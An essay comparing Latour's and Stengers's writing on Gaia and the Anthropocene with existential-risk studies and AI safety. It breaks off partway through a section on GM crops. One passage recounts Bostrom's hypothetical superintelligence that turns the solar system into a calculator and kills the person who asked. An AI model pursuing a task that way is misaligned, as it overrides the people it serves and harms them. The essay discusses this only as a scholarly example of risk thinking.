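# Anthropocene and Gaia Thinking Compared with Existential-Risk Accounts of AI

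## Background: Gaia, the Anthropocene and existential risk

Since about 2000, two bodies of writing about planetary catastrophe have developed. One comes from philosophy and the social study of science, much of it in French, and deals with what people are doing to the climate and the living world. Its best-known authors are Bruno Latour and Isabelle Stengers, and its main terms are "Gaia" and "the Anthropocene". The other is existential-risk studies, a mostly English-language field in which researchers ask what could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Many of them now rank artificial intelligence among the greatest risks. Writers in each group have paid little attention to the other.

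In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Yale University, sorted the ways humanity could come to an end into four classes, which he called bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. Bangs are sudden extinctions, and he ranked their causes roughly by how likely he thought them. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, nuclear war second, the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in third, and a "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth. In 2009 Stengers published *Au temps des catastrophes*, a book about climate change and capitalism. At the outset of the English translation, *In Catastrophic Times*, Stengers (2015) says that she will not describe what could happen. She compares the book to a remark in a debate that makes people pause before the argument resumes.

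Bostrom thinks that humanity can't learn about terminal disasters by trial and error, so somebody has to imagine them beforehand. Stengers thinks people have already been warned, and on that view a list of further disasters adds little. As she saw it, people knew by 2008 that the climate was changing and that growth as usual was making it worse, but hardly anyone knew what to do with that knowledge.

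### Gaia

The Gaia hypothesis came out of the search for life on Mars, which NASA asked the British scientist James Lovelock (1919–2022) to help with in the 1960s. According to Appleyard's *James Lovelock Looks Beyond Gaia*, Lovelock compared the atmospheres of Mars and Earth. Mars's air has little chemical activity, while Earth's is a mixture of gases that would react with one another and disappear if living things didn't keep replacing them. Lovelock concluded from this difference that Mars was lifeless.

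James Lovelock proposed the Gaia hypothesis in 1972 and developed it over the rest of the decade with the American microbiologist Lynn Margulis. They held that living things, air, oceans and soils form one coupled system. In their account, organisms change the chemistry and temperature of their surroundings, the altered surroundings favour some organisms over others, and this loop has kept Earth fit for life for billions of years. The novelist William Golding suggested the name, after the Greek goddess of the earth.

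The Gaia hypothesis combines an uncontroversial claim, that life alters its environment, with a disputed one, that life regulates the environment in its own favour. In a 1975 *New Scientist* article, Lovelock and Sidney Epton argued for regulation on the grounds that life has lasted some 3.5 billion years, although fairly small shifts in temperature, salinity or acidity could have ended it. This argument is weaker than it looks, because observers can exist only on a planet where life has survived. They would therefore find a long history of survival whether or not life regulates its environment.

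Biologists objected that natural selection works on things that reproduce and compete, and Earth does neither, so it could not have evolved to look after its inhabitants. Richard Dawkins said that the idea conflicted with Darwinian evolution. Stephen Jay Gould called Gaia a metaphor rather than a mechanism, and John Maynard Smith called it "an evil religion".

Lovelock's best reply was Daisyworld, a computer model he built with the atmospheric scientist Andrew Watson in 1983. It simulates a planet with black and white daisies under a sun whose heat slowly changes. Black daisies absorb sunlight and warm their surroundings, while white daisies reflect it and cool them. When the sun is weak, black daisies do better because they keep themselves warm, so they spread and warm the whole planet. As the sun strengthens, they overheat, and white daisies replace them and cool the planet. The daisies'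 growth alone keeps the temperature close to what suits them over a wide range of sunlight.

Daisyworld shows that climate regulation needs no foresight or planetary purpose, but it does not show that Earth works this way. Lovelock and Watson designed the model so that the trait that helps the plant also steadies the climate. If a trait helped the plant but harmed the climate, selection would still favor it and destabilize the climate.

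According to Monthly Review's *Has the Anthropocene been canceled?*, most scientists rejected Lovelock's version of Gaia, but its popularity encouraged them to study the planet as a whole. Latour and Stengers later gave the name different meanings. Latour insists that Gaia is neither an organism nor a single whole, and Stengers uses the word for an Earth that has intruded on human affairs and is indifferent to human reasons.

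### The Anthropocene and the planetary boundaries

Around 2000, the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen and the biologist Eugene Stoermer proposed that people had ended the Holocene, the fairly stable interval of the past 11,700 years, and called what came next the Anthropocene. In *The scientific life of Anthropocene beyond stratigraphy* (Mapping Ignorance, 2026), the philosopher of science José Luis Granados Mateo points out that their proposal diagnosed a change in the Earth system, and that such a diagnosis does not by itself create a division of geological time. To define an epoch, stratigraphers (geologists who study layers of rock and sediment) want a level in the layers that marks the same moment all over the world.

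The Anthropocene Working Group, which began in 2009, looked for a geological reference point for the start of the Anthropocene. It grew to more than thirty members, some of them from archaeology, the humanities and law. In October 2023 it proposed an epoch starting around 1950, when many indicators of human impact rise steeply together. The proposed reference point was in the bed of Crawford Lake in Ontario, where sediment settles in countable yearly layers. The layer from the autumn of 1952 contains plutonium from nuclear weapons tests.

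The Subcommission on Quaternary Stratigraphy, which covers roughly the last 2.6 million years, rejected the proposal in a vote that closed on 4 March 2024. The official account, *The Anthropocene* (2024) by the International Union of Geological Sciences (IUGS), gives four votes for, twelve against and three abstentions. The chairs of the other subcommissions then endorsed the result almost unanimously.

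The critics objected mainly to the proposed unit's start date and length, not to the claim that people have changed the planet. People were changing it long before 1950, through early farming, the colonisation of the Americas and the industrial revolution, and they did so at different times in different places, which fits badly with a single worldwide start date. A unit shorter than a human lifetime also looks odd on a scale whose units run to thousands or millions of years. Some geologists would rather call the Anthropocene an event, like the Great Oxygenation of more than two billion years ago, which geologists treat as a transformation of the planet but not as a formal unit of the time scale.

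The scientists who proposed the epoch have not given up. Some of them write in Hindustan Times' *Anthropocene was rejected as geological epoch* that nobody disputed their evidence, and that a formal definition would help everyone talk about the same thing. In the autumn of 2026 Georg Schäfer, Jürgen Renn and other researchers reopened the dispute in the journal *Earth's Future*. Schäfer says in Alto Adige's *Braccio di ferro sull'Antropocene, la bocciatura fu irregolare* that rejecting the proposal could have been legitimate, but he objects that the geologists never published an adequate scientific justification. He and his co-authors also hold that most of the votes were invalid under the union's own rules. The union had already insisted in 2024 that its officers followed the rules throughout. Renn joined the Working Group in 2024, so he is not a complete outsider, but he too says, in Berliner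 Zeitung's *Das Menschenzeitalter*, that he could live with any decision.

The decision stands for now, and the Anthropocene remains an informal term. This has made little difference outside stratigraphy. The IUGS itself expects natural and social scientists, politicians and the public to keep using the word. Rockström, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *We Are in the Anthropocene*, take the rejection into account and describe possible paths through the Anthropocene up to the year 3000. Latour's and Stengers's arguments do not depend on the vote either.

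Earth-system scientists have a more practical way of keeping score. In 2009 Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed nine planetary boundaries, limits for nine processes that keep the Earth system stable. Together the limits mark out what they call a safe operating space for humanity. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries now breached* (2025) lists seven that people have crossed:

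- climate change
- the integrity of the living world
- the conversion of land
- the use of fresh water
- flows of nutrients such as nitrogen and phosphorus
- the release of synthetic substances and other "novel entities"
- ocean acidification, which joined the list that year

The count in Globaïa's *Planetary Health Check 2026* (2026) is again seven of nine.

In this scheme, a boundary marks where the danger starts to grow, and a separate line further out marks high risk. Crossing a boundary makes large, abrupt or irreversible change more likely but doesn't mean the change has happened. Nobody can convert the count of seven breaches into a probability of human extinction, and the count might matter little to someone concerned with extinction. In his 2002 paper, for example, Bostrom classes moderate global warming and threats to biodiversity as disasters from which humanity could recover,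 though he says this doesn't make them acceptable.

### Latour, Stengers and science studies

Latour (1947–2022) and Stengers (born 1949) both belong to science and technology studies (STS). STS scholars study how scientists and engineers make knowledge and technologies, and how the results become involved in politics. They went to watch scientists at work, whereas historians and philosophers had long written about what scientists thought.

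Latour, a French philosopher who took up the methods of anthropology, was early to study scientists at work. For *Laboratory Life* (1979), he and the sociologist Steve Woolgar reported on daily work in Roger Guillemin's laboratory at the Salk Institute in California as though they were visiting a foreign people. According to Cayley's sympathetic account, *Gaia and the Path of the Earth* (2021), they and others like them found that a scientific fact depends on craft skill and on a long chain of instruments, funders, journals and colleagues that somebody has to maintain. Latour compared scientific knowledge to the railways, which reach all over the world but only where someone has laid track.

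Critics took this as a denial that facts are true. The philosophers Charles Taylor and Hubert Dreyfus gave the example of gold, which surely has the atomic number 79 even in places without any apparatus to measure it. In the 1990s the physicist Alan Sokal published a parody of fashionable theory in the journal *Social Text* and used its acceptance to argue against science studies in general. The gold example is a good objection to Latour's strongest claims, but not to the more modest finding that facts take work to establish and maintain, since such facts can still be sound.

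Two later books applied this to politics. In *We Have Never Been Modern* (French 1991, English 1993), Latour argued that modern societies officially sort the world into nature, which scientists speak for, and society, which politicians run, while producing things that belong to both. Climate change is an example. As a remedy, *Politics of Nature* (French 1999, English 2004) proposes that scientists openly act as representatives of the non-humans they study, in the same assemblies where people argue about everything else. Latour discussed Gaia at length in *Facing Gaia* (French 2015, English 2017).

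Stengers trained as a chemist before she became a philosopher, and made her career at the Université Libre de Bruxelles. She finished *Au temps des catastrophes* in October 2008, as the banking system was collapsing, and wrote that she saw no need to revise it. She explained that the crash belonged to a familiar story about growth and competition, while her subject was a different story that had begun alongside it. In the book she thanks Latour, an ally with whom she disagreed, for more than twenty years of "demanding objections". She was also cautious about the word "Anthropocene". In her preface to the 2015 translation, she suspects that its success signals a new grand narrative, in which an abstract "Man" discovers that he is transforming the Earth and must therefore take charge of it.

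### Existential-risk studies and AI safety

People worried about existential risk long before it became a field of study. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, trace the worry back through nineteenth-century fiction and an 1863 essay by Samuel Butler, which they credit with the first mention of a catastrophe caused by autonomous machines. Physicists took up the worry after 1945. Scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, with its Doomsday Clock, and in 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. Isaac Asimov's *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1979) was the first non-fiction book on the whole range of possible disasters.

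The field of existential risk dates from the early 2000s, and Bostrom's paper is usually treated as its starting point. He defined existential risk as a threat of extinction, or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's potential. Beard and Torres describe the early researchers as transhumanists, who hoped technology would carry humanity beyond its present biological limits and so counted the loss of that future as a disaster in itself. After 2009, support came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. With it came longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a leading moral priority. More recently, a group closer to disaster studies and environmental science has begun to study how global systems fail together. Many researchers have moved between these approaches, and none has replaced the others.

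AI safety overlaps with the study of existential risk but is not a branch of it. It is the research and policy work of preventing severe harm from AI systems, including the loss of human control over them, and many people do this work without any interest in ranking extinctions. It is still directly linked to Bostrom, whose 2002 paper describes a machine that is given a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a calculator to solve it, killing the person who asked. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought this concern to a wide readership.

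The two literatures share an ancestor in Rachel Carson, whose *Silent Spring* (1962) described the damage pesticides do. Beard and Torres count her among the forerunners of existential-risk studies. Appleyard thinks her evidence almost certainly came in part from the electron capture detector, an instrument for finding minute chemical traces. James Lovelock, who invented it, published a book about AI at the end of his life.

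The dates in the table below rule out the explanation that the two literatures had no contact because one came too late for the other. Translation caused some delay, since Stengers's book was not available in English until 2015, a year after *Superintelligence* came out. But two of Latour's main books were in English by 2004, and Bostrom wrote in English throughout.

| Years | Gaia, the Anthropocene and science studies | Existential risk and AI |
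|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Lovelock, *Gaia: A New Look at Life on Earth*; Latour and Woolgar, *Laboratory Life* | Asimov, *A Choice of Catastrophes* |
| 1991–2002 | Latour, *We Have Never Been Modern* (French 1991, English 1993) and *Politics of Nature* (French 1999, English 2004); Crutzen and Stoermer propose the Anthropocene (2000) | Bostrom, *Existential Risks* (2002) |
| 2009 | Stengers, *Au temps des catastrophes* (English 2015); planetary boundaries; Anthropocene Working Group | Effective altruism starts to grow |
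| 2014–2017 | Latour, *Face à Gaïa* (French 2015, English 2017) | Bostrom, *Superintelligence* (2014) |
| 2024 | Stratigraphers vote against an Anthropocene epoch | Beard and Torres, history of existential-risk studies |

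## Latour: a catastrophe already under way

Latour's main book on Gaia began as six lectures he gave in Edinburgh in February 2013. He rewrote them heavily and added two more before the French edition came out. The English version, *Facing Gaia* (Latour, 2017), starts with a dance he had pictured years earlier. A woman runs backwards from something that frightens her and keeps glancing behind her until she has to turn round. Then she sees something worse coming towards her, which her own flight has helped to create.

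The dancer stands for the people Latour calls the Moderns. In his view, they have been so busy escaping a backward past that they never looked where they were heading. In a lecture passage that the magazine Esse quotes, he suggests that what they called the future consisted only of the past they had rejected, with nothing realistic about things to come.

Latour prefers the word "mutation" to "ecological crisis" because a crisis passes, and he thinks what is happening now won't. He asks readers to imagine that people had responded to the warnings of thirty or forty years ago as they respond to a war. The rich countries would have changed their ways of life within four or five years, and by now grandparents would be taking children to museums about it. Instead, he says, a world war took place and hardly anybody noticed, and "we have probably lost it".

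Latour wants to know why people who had the facts carried on as before, and he has little interest in the odds of a catastrophe. He treats the ways they carried on as kinds of madness. Some deny the evidence or wait calmly for the problem to go away. Others want to take control of the whole planet by geo-engineering. Many more are depressed. The craziest of all, he says, are those who think existing institutions can still fix things by ordinary rational action. He admits that he gets rid of his own anguish by passing it on to other people.

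### "Nature" and "modern"

Latour thinks that people use both of these words to win arguments they haven't had.

People who appeal to nature claim to state facts that hold whatever anyone thinks, which makes their opponents look ignorant. But the parties to an ecological conflict have different interests and don't all accept the same authority, so Latour concludes that nobody can settle such a conflict by invoking Nature. He also denies that "nature" names a separate region of the world. He compares the word to "man" before feminism, when "man" meant everybody and "woman" meant a special case. In the same way, "nature" looks like the plain background and "culture" like the exception. He says you can't define either without defining the other, so he writes them as one term, Nature/Culture. For the same reason, he rejects the advice that humans should "return to nature", which only makes people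 protest that they don't want to live by candlelight.

People use the word "modern" to sort proposals into forward and backward. In *On a possible triangulation of some present political positions*, a lecture he gave in Berlin in May 2016, Latour describes a line that runs from the Land, meaning old local attachments, to the Globe, meaning a planet on which everyone has modernised. People place every political idea on this line, and they reject any idea that seems to lead back towards the Land before they examine it. He compares the effect to a ratchet.

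*Bruno Latour, 1947–2022*, a sympathetic obituary by his fellow philosopher Maniglier, explains that Latour accepted modernisation as a fact, though a puzzling one, but regarded the claim that it was necessary as propaganda. Maniglier traces this view to the Ivory Coast, where the young Latour wrote a report on why companies struggled to fill their posts with Ivorians. There he saw modernisation arrive as a colonial demand, accompanied by violence and misunderstanding and presented as the only possible future.

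### The New Climatic Regime and geostory

In *Facing Gaia*, Latour uses "New Climatic Regime" for a situation in which the physical setting that the Moderns took for granted has become unstable, as if the scenery had climbed on stage to act alongside the players. The name plays on the *ancien régime*, the old order that the French Revolution ended. He adapted it from Stefan Aykut and Amy Dahan, who study climate negotiations and used "climatic regime" for the attempt to govern carbon dioxide as if it were one more pollutant. Latour widened the term to cover politics as a whole. He thinks questions about justice, identity and who belongs where now depend on what is happening to the ground people live on.

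Latour's favourite illustration is the Paris climate conference of December 2015. Each of 189 governments had described how it meant to develop over the coming decades. He says in the Berlin lecture that once the delegates added the plans together, they could see that no planet could hold them all. He compares the public to passengers on a plane whose pilot announces that the runway called Global has vanished. Some sip their whisky, while others demand to turn back to the Land. The pilot then reports that the Land has vanished too, because the nations people want to return to never existed in the form they imagine.

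Latour therefore looks for a third place to land. He calls it Earth or Gaia in this lecture, and "the Terrestrial" in his next book, *Down to Earth* (French 2017, English 2018). It is the layer at the planet's surface, a few kilometres thick, where water, soil, rock and living things interact to make life possible. He argues that from this perspective people can ask whether a policy brings them nearer to a place they can live in, which changes what it means to call the policy progressive or reactionary.

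"Geostory" is Latour's word for history told with the Earth as one of its characters. Historians used to treat the landscape as a still background to human action. Latour wants an account in which soil, oceans and gases also act and get responses. Corrêa and Magnelli (2020), in *L'apocalypse de Gaïa*, a close reading of the book, explain that for him the Mississippi, carbon dioxide and Napoleon all start on an equal footing. A writer has to find out what each can do by following what it does. Latour credits Lovelock with showing that the Earth reacts, as Galileo showed that it moves.

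Latour told the Berlin audience that our ability to say what is coming "has never been as poor as it is today", because the earth sciences rely on records of the past and the Earth no longer behaves as it did. This is too strong, since climate scientists also work from physics and can project the planet's average temperature much better than the fate of one valley. But the claim explains why he makes no predictions of his own despite his great alarm.

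### Living after the end

Latour knows that oil companies have paid people to cast doubt on climate science, but he doesn't think this explains why so many others were so ready to stay calm. In the fifth and sixth lectures, he explains that readiness through the history of religion.

Latour starts with the Egyptologist Jan Assmann, who describes how the peoples of the ancient Mediterranean compared their gods and translated the names, much as they translated other words. Monotheists broke with this custom because they held that one religion was true and the rest were false, which left nothing to translate. From then on, Latour argues, people could be certain in a way that made everyone else wrong.

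Early Christians expected the world to end, but they did not claim to know when or how. They lived in the time of the end, which made ordinary, passing life matter and left its outcome open. Latour admires Augustine for keeping the city of God separate from the earthly city, and calls this a "wise and precarious solution".

The next step comes from Eric Voegelin (1901–1985), a German-American political philosopher. Voegelin thought that Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century abbot, had moved the end into history by foretelling a perfect age on earth. He called this "immanentisation", bringing heaven down into the world, and called those who attempted it gnostics, after ancient sects that claimed to know with certainty and despised matter. He counted modern political movements among their heirs.

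Latour extends this account to the Moderns as a whole, who believe that the decisive break has already come, through science, revolution or progress, and that they live after the end. They think things may still improve or go wrong, but nothing can end. De Freitas (2020), in *Science studies and the metamorphic multiple earth*, quotes Latour's line that for them "nothing serious can happen any longer". A warning about the end of their world sounds to them like a superstition their ancestors outgrew. They also think of the Earth as inert matter, so they don't expect it to react against them. If this is right, more information won't make them take the danger seriously, since they never lacked it.

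Latour says that the people who call ecologists too apocalyptic have themselves set off catastrophes and then confused everyone about what an apocalypse is. He wants his readers to live in the time of the end again, which means accepting that this world is finite and no longer neglecting it. He even asks them to stop relying on hope, because hope lets people wait for the trouble to pass. Corrêa and Magnelli call the resulting politics *moins-pire-isme*, or "less-worse-ism", in which the job is to find the least bad way through as things get worse.

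Latour also draws on Günther Anders, a German philosopher who wrote about the atomic bomb. A copy of the original lecture text, Latour's *Facing Gaia* (2015), has an epigraph in which Anders envies people who could still choose between a bad world and a good one. Anders writes that those who live under the threat of the end have to choose between a world and no world. This is about as close as Latour gets to Bostrom's question, but Bostrom took the possibility of no world as a reason to list the ways it might come about, while Latour takes it as a reason to look again at the existing world.

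The weak point in Latour's argument is its history. His claim that twelfth-century theology made twenty-first-century motorists indifferent is hard to test, and he sometimes argues from coincidence. He makes much of the year 1610, when several important events happened, but a shared date does not show that they are connected. Galileo published his first discoveries with the telescope that year, and an assassin killed Henry IV of France. The historian of science Stephen Toulmin took that murder as the moment when Europe gave up on tolerance and began to demand certainty. Two scientists have also proposed 1610 as the start of the Anthropocene, because by then some fifty-four million Native Americans had died, forests had grown back over their land, and carbon dioxide in the air had fallen to a low point.

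A harder problem is that Moderns sometimes act on warnings. Scientists reported the ozone hole in 1985, and by 1987 governments had agreed to cut the gases that caused it. Latour could answer that those gases were easy to replace, whereas the Moderns use fossil fuels in everything they make. This is fair, but it attributes inaction mainly to costs and interests, so Joachim of Fiore's influence explains much less.

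### Friends and enemies

If nature can't act as judge, something else has to settle the conflict. Latour turns to Carl Schmitt (1888–1985), a German jurist who joined the Nazi party and thought politics rests on telling friends from enemies. Latour calls Schmitt "toxic but indispensable" and says everything depends on the dose.

Latour borrows Schmitt's distinction between police work and war. Using force against one side of a conflict is police work if a judge stands above both sides, and war if no judge does. Climate scientists long behaved as though Nature were the judge and their opponents were merely mistaken, but the opponents refused to recognise that judge. Latour concludes that there is a war and that people should say so. In the abstract of his fifth Edinburgh lecture, *War of the Worlds* (Latour, 2013), he argues that people must recognise the state of war and name their enemies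 before diplomacy can begin. He reasons that people can make peace with an enemy but can only correct someone who is merely wrong.

Latour's enemies are mainly climate deniers and others who dull people's sense of what is happening. The "Earthbound" are on the other side and accept that they depend on a limited Earth. The two sides don't follow national borders. Latour defines a territory as everything an agent needs to survive, however far away, so the conflict includes oceans and soils too. In May 2015, students in Nanterre staged a climate conference based on these ideas, in which oceans, endangered species and cities had delegations alongside states.

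A passage in the Berlin lecture shows why Latour needs enemies. He tells his audience to ask a farmer about agronomy, an Amazonian Indian about modern forestry, and an oil executive about climate science, and he says that no discipline can any longer dismiss their answers as merely subjective. The farmer and the Amazonian are good examples for his case, but the oil executive is not. If science can't overrule the executive, his opponents have to defeat him politically, and Schmitt gives Latour a way to talk about that. This is an awkward position for a defender of climate science. De Freitas notes that Latour himself admits his earlier criticism of scientific authority probably gave some help to deniers.

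### Seven planets

In *We don't seem to live on the same planet*, a lecture given at Harvard in October 2018, Latour plays a game. He takes the insult that political opponents live on different planets literally, and tests each by asking whether the land people live from matches the land they recognise, in law and in feeling, as their own.

People on planet Globalization fail Latour's test. They belong to nation-states but live off what the historian Kenneth Pomeranz called "ghost acreage", land elsewhere that feeds and supplies them and that no map of their own country shows. Latour illustrates the gap with Earth Overshoot Day, the date by which people have used up what the planet can renew in a year. For 2018 he gives 5 May for France and 15 March for the United States. These are the dates by which humanity would have used up the year's supply if everyone consumed as the French or the Americans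 do. Sustaining that consumption would take about three Earths at the French rate and five at the American rate. The dates therefore measure how much people consume, while Latour's test concerns whose land they use. A large, thinly populated country could live entirely off its own soil and still get an early date.

Latour finds the "human" of Planet Anthropocene too abstract, although humanity and the Earth seem at first to fit each other, since humanity has grown as large as the Earth and the Earth reacts to it. In the models of Earth-system scientists, people appear as one box among others, next to vegetation and ocean currents, and nobody can recognise a home in that.

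The inhabitants of Latour's planet Exit are a few people who have concluded that there isn't enough Earth for everyone's freedom and have decided to keep the freedom for themselves, with no plan for the billions they leave behind. Latour's emblem for the planet is the red Tesla that Elon Musk shot into space, which Musk called "silly and fun". Latour says the inhabitants hope before long to escape the limited Earth by downloading their "mortal bodies into a mix of robots, DNA, clouds, and AI", and he adds that on Exit "technology is transcendence". In case getting to Mars takes too long, they also buy a bunker, preferably in New Zealand.

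The essay mentions AI only in that clause. Latour treats it as one of several materials for an escape, and doesn't discuss AI systems that might harm people or slip out of their control. This omission is odd, because he argued throughout his career that non-human things act. His earlier essay "Love Your Monsters" urged people to look after what they make, so hostility to technology as such doesn't explain it. He seems to have encountered AI mainly as part of a rich man's fantasy of escape.

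Some of the early existential-risk researchers would be drawn to the planet Exit, because they were transhumanists and hoped to outgrow the body. But they don't quite fit there. Bostrom's definition of existential risk concerns the future of humanity as a whole, so it would be strange for him to welcome a plan that saved a few and abandoned billions. *Coping with Planetary Wars* (Guinard, Lin and Latour 2020), which revised the scheme for an exhibition in Taipei, renamed the planet "Escape". It kept the transhumanism, Mars and the bunkers but dropped the mention of AI.

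Planet Security attracts the people whom Exit abandons. They ask for walls and an identity because they can no longer expect prosperity. Latour thinks Security is now the largest planet, and that its people also fail the test because the homeland they defend is an idea unconnected to any real land. Planet Modernity, by contrast, is fading. It is the Europe of Galileo and Descartes, before coal and colonies let its inhabitants forget what they depended on to live.

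People on planet Terrestrial, the landing place of *Down to Earth*, could pass the test, because their political decisions would cover the same land, creatures and distant places that keep them alive. Latour admits this planet is hard to define and not very attractive. The last planet, Vindication, belongs to the peoples whom modernisers called primitive and who can now answer back. He cites Déborah Danowski and Eduardo Viveiros de Castro, for whose book he wrote a foreword, on these peoples' skill at surviving.

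All seven planets pull on everyone at once. The only probability Latour gives in the essay is that of the planets merging into one common world, which he puts at nil. He adds that this is fortunate, because Security is the biggest planet.

### Objections and replies

Critics on the left object that Latour neglects capitalism. Reviewing *Facing Gaia* for the LSE, Alexandre Leskanich finds that it never mentions ideology or political economy, and that in its theory nothing has more power than anything else. The media theorist McKenzie Wark makes the complaint more precisely in *Bruno Latour* (2017). Wark grants that Latour mentions the fossil-fuel business in passing, but says he leaves out labour, the work by which people change the Earth. On Wark's reading, Latour blames bad ideas about nature for making the world uninhabitable, while Wark would blame the mode of production, colonial extraction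 and the ruling class.

Latour has part of an answer. He says in the Berlin lecture that Europeans would never have dreamt of endless progress without coal and colonies, and he uses the word capitalism. He also holds that a writer should discover how strong agents are by following them, not assume it at the outset, so he is not claiming that they are all equally strong. But he never says who would have to give up what, and his Moderns include both the executive and the refinery worker, who have different shares of the profit and of the blame.

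Wark also attacks Latour's distrust of the Globe. Latour insists that nobody can see the planet whole, because everyone looks at it from somewhere inside. Wark replies that climate scientists do model it whole, by computer simulation, and that people know about the Anthropocene only because of such models. Latour could correctly point out that the global picture depends on particular instruments that someone has to maintain, such as those at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, whose carbon dioxide record he discusses. But Wark's argument is stronger here, because that dependence doesn't make the global picture any less reliable.

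Latour's politics draw sharper criticism. Wark objects that he leans on Schmitt, Voegelin and other conservatives, and that he enlists indigenous peoples in a European revolt against modernity. Latour would also begin any negotiation by asking each party what land it belongs to, which Wark, whose loyalties are to labour and the future, compares to a visa check. Latour does reject the nationalists' version of land, calling the countries they want to return to fantasies and describing territories as webs of dependence that cross borders. Migrants and wage workers might still find his first question unfriendly. De Freitas adds that he pays too little attention to differences of power between the negotiating parties.

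Other readers took Latour's talk of several planets to mean that he had stopped believing in facts. Maniglier answers that there is one Earth with several possible, mutually exclusive futures, and that people choose which one their descendants will get by choosing how to live. If temperatures rise by three or four degrees, that choice binds many generations. This reading is sensible and does not undermine the findings of the earth sciences.

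Latour does not rank risks, so he doesn't help a reader decide whether to worry more about the climate, a pandemic or AI. An existential-risk researcher would notice this first, but none of these critics dwells on it. Latour could fairly reply that he was explaining why people ignore warnings, and that they would ignore a ranking too.

Latour's own account depends on forecasts. The warnings he blames the Moderns for not acting on thirty or forty years ago were mostly predictions, made before most of the damage had appeared. In a note to the first lecture he also defends the precautionary principle, which he takes to mean that people should act even when they aren't certain. Someone who holds both views can't dismiss a warning about AI just because the disaster hasn't happened yet, and would need to ask how good the warning is.

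## Stengers: answering a catastrophe without forecasting it

Latour asked why people had ignored the warnings, whereas Stengers is more interested in people who have heard them, believe them and carry on anyway. She says that *In Catastrophic Times* grew out of a remark she made during a Belgian television debate about global warming, that "we" were "exceptionally ill-equipped" to deal with what was happening. The remark was about the people and institutions that would have to respond, so it didn't depend on an estimate of future warming.

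### Two histories

Stengers describes people as suspended between two histories. The first is the history of growth, in which countries and firms compete and everyone knows they have to work harder, accept reforms and not fall behind, but hardly anyone can say where this leads. The second is the history of what growth has set off, in which people can see well enough what is happening to the climate, the soil and the water, but not what to do about it.

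Governments try to live in both histories. They ask people to buy cars because the economy depends on it, but also to watch their carbon footprint. Stengers calls this condition "cold panic" and the officials and politicians who manage it "our guardians", a translation of *nos responsables*. She means that they are responsible for us, for keeping the public calm and willing, and not for the future. In the review *Isabelle Stengers, In Catastrophic Times*, Beuret (2017) stresses that these managers actively produce the panic. Stengers adds that they share it, and that many of them quietly hope for a miracle.

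Stengers thinks the danger is barbarism, a word she takes from Rosa Luxemburg, who wrote in prison in 1915 that the future held either socialism or barbarism. For Stengers, barbarism means that people slowly get used to things they once found intolerable, saying each time that unfortunately there is no choice. Her example is New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, where the rich found shelter and the authorities abandoned the poor. She fears the same will happen across the planet, with solar panels for the rich. This is a kind of forecast, but it has no date or probability, and it is about how people will treat one another.

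Stengers also relies on other people's forecasts. She says observations are making the most pessimistic climate predictions more probable. In the 2015 preface, she writes that there is enough fuel in the ground to start runaway warming, that Earth might then become uninhabitable for humans, and that nobody would be left to learn whether it was dead like Venus. Climate scientists think burning fossil fuels is very unlikely to produce another Venus. An existential-risk researcher would want to write a whole paper on that scenario, but Stengers gives it a few lines and returns to the firms that sell the fuel.

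In the preface, Stengers also recalls that around 2008 many Europeans expected the United States to mobilise against climate change as it had in the Second World War. This didn't happen, and she admits she didn't foresee that. By her figures, the share of Americans who took climate change seriously fell from 71 to 44 per cent between 2007 and 2011.

### Naming Gaia

Stengers says that naming a thing gives it "the power to make us feel and think" in a certain way. She doesn't claim that the name reveals what the thing really is, so the test of a name is what people do once they have it. "Global warming" sounds like a problem for specialists, while "the intrusion of Gaia" suggests an uninvited arrival.

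A friend asked Stengers why she chose Gaia rather than Ouranos or Chronos, who were more frightening gods. She kept the name partly because scientists had used it, and she doesn't want to set science against other kinds of knowledge. She accepts Lovelock and Margulis's idea of a coupled system, in which a change in one part can set off changes in all the others. But she thinks Lovelock went too far when he supposed that this coupling keeps the planet steady, like a healthy body. Her Gaia, which she calls "ticklish", is closer to the goddess that peasants feared before the Greeks gave their gods a sense of justice.

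Stengers's Gaia has no intentions towards anyone. Its reaction may be out of all proportion to what people did, like a shrug at the touch of a midge. It will hit the poorest regions first, although they did the least to cause it, so nobody can read it as a punishment. Stengers objects when Lovelock writes of Gaia's revenge, because revenge is aimed at somebody. She also doesn't think Gaia is in danger. Many species are, but the microorganisms that did most to make the planet habitable will survive.

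Lovelock thought humanity might have to shrink to about 500 million to live reasonably well with Gaia. Stengers calls such calculations murderous and obscene. In her account, Gaia asks for nothing, so anyone who recommends the disappearance of billions of people is speaking only for themselves, not for Gaia.

It also follows that nobody will ever be able to announce "problem solved". People used to take a stable climate for granted. Now they know that it depends on processes they can upset, and they would have to keep this in mind even if temperatures stopped rising tomorrow. Even the agreement to protect the ozone layer works only as long as governments enforce it. Stengers uses the point against people waiting for a technical fix and against her own allies on the left, some of whom want to defeat capitalism first and deal with the rest later. She tells them that there is no "afterwards",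 and that people have to struggle against capitalism and learn to live with Gaia at the same time.

In Public Seminar (2015), McKenzie Wark compares Stengers's Gaia with rival names such as "capitalocene", "metabolic rift" and "slow violence", and calls it compelling, though nobody knows whether it is a better choice than the others. By Stengers's test, the answer would depend on what readers do with the name. Some will surely take Gaia for a goddess who cares about them, a misunderstanding Stengers spends several pages trying to prevent.

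### Genetically modified crops

Stengers says she couldn't have written the book without the European dispute over genetically modified (GM) crops. The experts had expected the crops to be introduced without controversy, as one more improvement in farming. In France, the Commission for Biomolecular Engineering began by asking whether a modified plant was dangerous in itself. It gradually accepted that modified rapeseed could pass on genes for herbicide resistance and considered monitoring this once farmers were growing the crop. Stengers points out that the commercial crop would then have been part of the experiment.

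Maize has no related wild plants in Europe, so the commission saw no such problem and recommended three varieties. On 12 February 1997 the prime minister, Alain Juppé, refused to authorise them. Scientists disagreed in public, activists had started to act, and after mad cow disease few people trusted official experts. The commission's supporters thought the government had given in to irrational fear.

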